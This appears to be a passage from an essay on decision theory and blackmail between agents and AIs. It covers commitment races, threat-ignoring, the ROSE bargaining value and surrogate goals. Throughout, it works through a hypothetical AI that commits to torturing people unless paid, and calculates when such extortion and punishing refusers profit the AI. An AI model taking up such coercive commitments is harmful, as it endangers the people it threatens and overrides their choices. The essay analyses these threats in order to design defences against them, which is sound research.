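The Baron works out her reply to each tactic and picks blackmail, the only one that earns him anything. She pays and he keeps quiet. Revealing the affair would have hurt him as much as her, but Armstrong argues that the size of his loss doesn't matter because he never has to reveal it. He could also threaten to burn down his palace, or even to turn on an unfriendly AI, as long as she still believed him. But the size of his loss is irrelevant only if she is certain to pay. The indifferent AI has less to lose than the Baron if its target might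 refuse, since a refusal would leave it only 1 worse off.

Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The Baron chooses a tactic that depends on what the Countess does and correctly expects her to treat it as fixed, but she can't do the same to him. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the player, who has to accept the predictor's rule for filling the boxes and choose accordingly.

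Two people can't both hold this position over each other, but a third person can hold it over the Baron. Armstrong suggests the Countess's brother, the Archduke. He might threaten to shoot the Baron if the Baron blackmails her or reveals the affair unprompted, and promise to leave him alone otherwise.

The model assumes that the Countess adapts to the Baron, so it doesn't prove that she is helpless. If she would never pay, he would lose 100 by blackmailing her, and he would do better to keep quiet and leave them both at 0. In Armstrong's sketch of the two programs, the Baron first checks the Countess's source code to see whether she would accept his behavior as fixed, but the sketch doesn't specify what he does if she wouldn't. One commenter similarly objected that the workshop had concluded only that the Baron can blackmail a Countess designed in a particular way, not that she is unable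 to change.

### What does it mean to commit first?

Another commenter asked what would stop the Countess from committing never to respond to blackmail. Someone answered that whoever commits first wins. Once the Baron has bound himself, her later commitment is worthless because he will carry out his threat anyway. If she had committed earlier and he had known about it, he wouldn't have made the threat. So the threat is evidence that she didn't commit in time.

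A third commenter argued that neither side can commit first, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, including those it has never considered. The agent can discover a commitment in itself or reveal one to others, but there is no moment when the commitment comes into existence. The commenter asked whether it would matter in counterfactual mugging if Omega had tossed the coin a thousand years ago, long before the player had thought about such things. Their opponent agreed that it wouldn't.

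By the end they mostly agreed. Committing first means making your commitment known to the other side while it is still willing to adapt, so an agent that would never adapt can't be too late to commit. A UDT agent therefore doesn't lose merely because the AI acted earlier. It can follow the policy it would have wanted before it knew anything about the AI, but an updateless AI can do the same.

The philosopher Derek Parfit considers both kinds of commitment in section 8 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a world in which everyone can see everyone else's dispositions. Someone in that world could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when this is worse for him, because others would believe him and give in. Threat-fulfillers could enslave the rest by threatening to destroy everybody, themselves included. Parfit's remedy is to become a threat-ignorer, who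 ignores threats even when this is worse for him. A threat-fulfiller who saw this disposition would leave him alone, since any threat would fail and the threat-fulfiller would then have to carry it out.

Parfit also describes how ignoring threats could go wrong. A threat-fulfiller with a bomb shares an island with a threat-ignorer. The threat-fulfiller forgets that the other man now ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat. Similarly, Schwarz thinks an agent should pay once a blackmail demand has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares would defend the refusal, but they couldn't guarantee that the threat-fulfiller would always remember not to threaten someone who ignores threats.

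### Why an AI might ignore refusals

An agent may refuse to pay so that AIs won't threaten it, but an AI can likewise commit to carrying out its threats so that agents will pay. This symmetry objection to refusing blackmail applies to updateless agents as much as to any others.

Suppose the agent can either refuse all blackmailers or make an exception for AIs that have committed to torturing people regardless. The indifferent AI can either make this commitment or leave refusers alone.

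| | Agent refuses all blackmailers | Agent pays AIs that have bound themselves |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves refusers alone | Agent 0, AI 0 | Agent 0, AI 0 |
| AI binds itself | Agent −100, AI −1 | Agent −15, AI +9 |

If the AI can see the agent's policy and adapts to it, the agent should always refuse to pay. The AI would exploit any exception by committing to its threat, but it has nothing to gain from an agent that always refuses. If instead the agent adapts to the AI, the AI should commit to its threat, because the agent will then prefer paying (−15) to letting the torture happen (−100). The payoffs alone don't determine which side will adapt.

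The AI has less to lose than the agent by guessing wrong. As with ordinary blackmail, the gamble is worthwhile for the AI if the chance of payment is above 10%, whereas the agent should refuse only if refusing would stop more than 85% of the AIs that would otherwise blackmail it.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, raises the symmetry objection against the idea that sophisticated AIs will avoid conflict by making fair demands and often rejecting unfair ones. This policy works if the other side chooses its best response to it. But the AI following the policy isn't choosing a best response to the other side, because it doesn't want to be exploited. DiGiovanni asks why it should be confident that the other side won't reason similarly.

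The policy would also work if all capable AIs arrived at it by the same reasoning, so that each could treat its own choice as settling the others'. DiGiovanni also doubts that they would reason alike. Two AIs might share a decision theory but model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. Whether a bargaining method works depends on the opponent, so AIs that have faced different opponents may learn different methods. They may also have to make important bargaining decisions before they are capable enough to converge.

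This can lead to a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before learning what the other has done. An AI in a hurry may commit to something foolish because it hasn't thought of a better option. Updatelessness may help, because the AI can later do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to. But it doesn't remove the conflict between two AIs that have each thought carefully and want different outcomes. Each will ignore what it learns about the other's demand, because using it would weaken its bargaining position. They are then like two drivers in Chicken who choose at the same moment. Each will go straight if it started out confident enough that the other would swerve.

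Martín Soto (2024) emphasizes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an updateless agent's policy depends on the beliefs it started with. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that only 5% of AIs would blackmail it whatever its policy, while the AI thinks that half of all agents would make an exception and pay. Given these beliefs, the agent's best policy is to refuse, and the AI's is to commit to torturing unless it is paid. The AI then carries out the torture in full, although neither side has miscalculated. An agent that has resolved not to act on what it learns may also keep following a mistaken starting belief after seeing evidence against it.

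Neither writer argues that such disasters will be common. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. But he thinks people are too confident about this, and the table supports him, since an agent can't infer which row it is in from being updateless.

### Doing at least as well as a rock

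Yudkowsky tries to show that the target has the advantage by arguing that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* quotes his example, the nuclear prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The nuclear version adds a third option, Nuke, which leaves both players at −100 if either chooses it.

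A player whose source code is visible could threaten to choose Nuke unless the other player cooperates while he defects. He would have no reason to threaten a rock that always defects, because the rock can't respond. An agent that gives in to the threat therefore does worse than the rock, but one that can agree to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation does better than the rock.

The post's writer then offers a reason to nuke the rock anyway, which is to deter the other victims from resisting. Armstrong's extorter has the same reason to punish a victim who resists.

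Punishing agents that refuse to pay can be profitable for the indifferent AI. Suppose it deals with ten agents that pay and ten that refuse. If it blackmails only the payers, it gains 90. If it also tortures the refusers' people, it loses 10 and ends up with 80. That is still the better policy if sparing the refusers would lead at least two payers to stop paying, because eight payers would bring in only 72. This AI accepts the loss only to protect its income, so Yudkowsky's exception for opponents that will accept a loss to punish a way of deciding may have to cover ordinary blackmailers.

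The AI's plan works only if enough agents pay. If all twenty refused, it would lose 20 by torturing everyone's people and would do better to leave them alone. So the rock argument is good advice for a large group of agents that reason alike, but it is less reliable for one agent among many that reason differently.

The blackmailer can also act like a rock, making the same move whatever others do. The post's writer describes himself as a rock that always plays "Hawk", the aggressive move, and asks whether a follower of logical decision theory would really get them both nuked. Yudkowsky's standard, that an agent should do at least as well as a rock, applies to the AI too. A rock that tortures people until somebody pays gets a payoff of 9 from every agent that gives in to rocks. How well a rock does depends on how others treat it, so we can't use the comparison to decide who should adapt.

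There are other reasons to think refusers have the advantage. Potential victims all benefit if nobody pays, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Someone who commits to refusing also loses nothing until they are threatened, whereas an AI loses something every time it blackmails a refuser. In the 2010 thread, a commenter argued on similar grounds that committing to blackmail people who won't pay is "qualitatively different" from committing not to pay.

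The AI has some advantages, though. It can decide when to act, possibly before the agent has thought about blackmail, and in the running example it risks 1 while the agent risks 100. I expect refusers to do well where AIs meet many similar agents and can see their policies, but nobody has shown that they must.

### Bargaining rules that reward threats less

Another approach is to look for a bargaining rule that both sides could accept and that gives them little reason to make threats. In 2022, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Diffractor worked on this in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* and a longer sequel.

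Diffractor started from an existing rule, the CoCo value, for players who can pay each other. The players choose the outcome with the largest total payoff. To divide it, they imagine a fight in which each tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, then split the gain from avoiding the fight equally. But this rewards players for finding new ways to harm each other. If a player acquires an option that she doesn't care about, but that her opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 for not using it.

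The running example shows how much a blackmailer could gain this way. Suppose, just for this calculation, that both sides' payoffs are amounts of money and that they bargain before any torture starts. In the imagined fight, the indifferent AI would end up at −1 and the agent at −100. The CoCo value gives the AI half the difference, or 49.5. If the AI could torture ten times as many people and still lose only 1, it would get 499.5.

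Diffractor objects that the AI would choose torture in the fight only because it expects the rule to reward that choice. If negotiations really failed, the AI would wish it had chosen something else. So the agent should take a fallback seriously only if it would be the other side's best option when negotiations fail. Torture passes this test for the AI that enjoys it, but not for the indifferent AI.

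The sequel turned this idea into a rule called the ROSE value. The rule is simplest when one player acts and the other can only pay. The acting player gets as much as it could have gotten by acting only for its own benefit, and the paying player gets the rest of the largest total the two could reach.

| | Indifferent AI | AI that enjoys torture |
|---|---|---|
| Most the AI can get by pleasing itself | 0, without torture | 3, with torture |
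| Largest total for the AI and the agent | 0, without torture | 0, without torture |
| AI's share | 0 | 3 |
| Agent's share | 0 | −3 |

The agent therefore pays the indifferent AI nothing and pays the other one 3, or slightly more. This matches the 2010 answer and also specifies how much to pay. Diffractor proved that, in this simple case, no other rule meets five conditions. These include that neither player does worse than it could guarantee on its own, and that nothing changes if a player gets a button that lets it destroy the other's payoff without any loss to itself. When both players can act, the ROSE value is the average of two cases. In each case, a different player takes the initiative and pays the other as little as the other will accept.

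Diffractor admits that the rule doesn't stop all threats. The button does the same damage whatever the victim does, but a blackmailer can threaten to spoil every option except giving in. For example, an AI might build a machine that automatically tortures people unless the victim pays. The ROSE value rewards some conditional threats like this, but the reward depends on how much the blackmailer gains when the victim gives in, not on how much the victim would otherwise suffer, so crueler torture wouldn't raise the payment. Diffractor later reported a candidate rule that provably avoids the problem, but said it still needed a lot of work.

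The rule also helps only if the AI accepts it. One reader objected that Diffractor's argument about fallbacks isn't updateless. An updateless player might commit to a fallback it would hate to carry out, because the commitment gets it a better deal. The Baron reasons the same way. An AI that can get 9 by binding itself has no obvious reason to accept a rule that gives it 0.

### Threatening something harmless

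The parties may find it easier to agree on making failed threats less destructive than on who should give in. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced one way to do this, the safe Pareto improvement, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). It changes how the parties bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would have used. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair, or even know how their representatives will bargain.

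In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, each party has a representative bargain for it in a modified game. If the modified game has the same structure as the original, the representatives should play it the same way and reach a corresponding outcome. The parties can then design the modified game so that the outcomes corresponding to conflict do less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which also published DiGiovanni's post, mentions single combat between champions as a possible, though imperfect, historical precedent.

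Surrogate goals are a leading example. The agent could use a representative that minds a billion empty simulations as much as a billion tortured people. Suppose the AI is committed to threatening either real torture or empty simulations, and that it loses 1 by starting the torture but only 0.9 by starting the empty simulations. The representative is equally likely to refuse either threat. The agent's results count only the suffering and the payment, since those are what it really cares about.

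| Chance of refusal | Agent, real torture | Agent, empty simulations | AI, real torture | AI, empty simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −15 | −10 | +9 | +9.1 |
| 40% | −49 | −6 | +5 | +5.1 |
| 100% | −100 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |

The AI does slightly better with empty simulations in every row, so it has a reason to switch. The agent also does better, and gains most when the representative refuses. This approach is attractive when two commitments might conflict, because nobody has to work out in advance which side will give in.

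Keeping the chance of refusal the same is difficult. Once the AI has switched to empty simulations, a refusal harms nobody, so the agent would prefer its representative to refuse every time. That would raise the agent's average payoff from −6, at a 40% chance of refusal, to 0. An AI that expects this change will keep threatening real people.

In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk set out two conditions that might reassure the AI. Under participation independence, the representative bargains exactly as it would have if the AI had declined to switch. Under foreknowledge independence, it bargains as it would have if it had known beforehand that the AI would decline. A representative could meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might refuse 60% of the time because it expects most AIs to switch, and keep to that rate even when one doesn't. If it had known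 that this AI wouldn't switch, it might have refused only 40% of the time. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

The order of decisions matters for the same reason. If the agent decides how often to refuse while expecting a representative to face the threats, it can be stubborn without risking harm to anyone it cares about. The agent should first give the representative the surrogate goal, then let the representative decide how to bargain. The representative will then treat the empty simulations as a real loss and have no reason to be more stubborn than the agent would have been.

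In a method called renegotiation, each side keeps its goals and submits a program that bargains as it would have anyway. If bargaining fails and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes a less destructive outcome, which they accept if the proposals match. The center gives the example of two AIs arguing over what values to give a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then fight over control without the device.

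DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each side would want to use a program of this kind and would end up no worse off than if it had met all of the other side's demands. In the torture case, the agent would then lose at most 15 even after refusing, instead of 100.

An AI might still decline a milder outcome. In his 2023 post, DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Clippy that is confident a friendly AI will back down to avoid a terrible conflict. If Clippy agrees to a milder outcome, the friendly AI has less to fear and may demand more. The friendly AI could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to verify what the friendly AI would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which may be much harder than checking its current demand.

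The 2024 result assumes that each side can verify such things and that they commit independently. The second assumption leaves out an AI that announces its commitment early to influence the agent. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but the center still wants to check, since moving first changes the incentives. The parties might also insist on different improvements. If one wanted empty simulations and the other a milder real punishment, they would have to bargain over which to use.

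The center's main practical worry is that people or AIs will rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, a developer might forbid its AI ever to change its values without human approval, which would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is left to ask. The center suggests an exception for that case. An AI could also rule out an arrangement by making a hasty commitment. If the indifferent AI has already bound itself to torture real people until somebody pays, it can no longer switch to empty simulations, even though both sides would prefer that.
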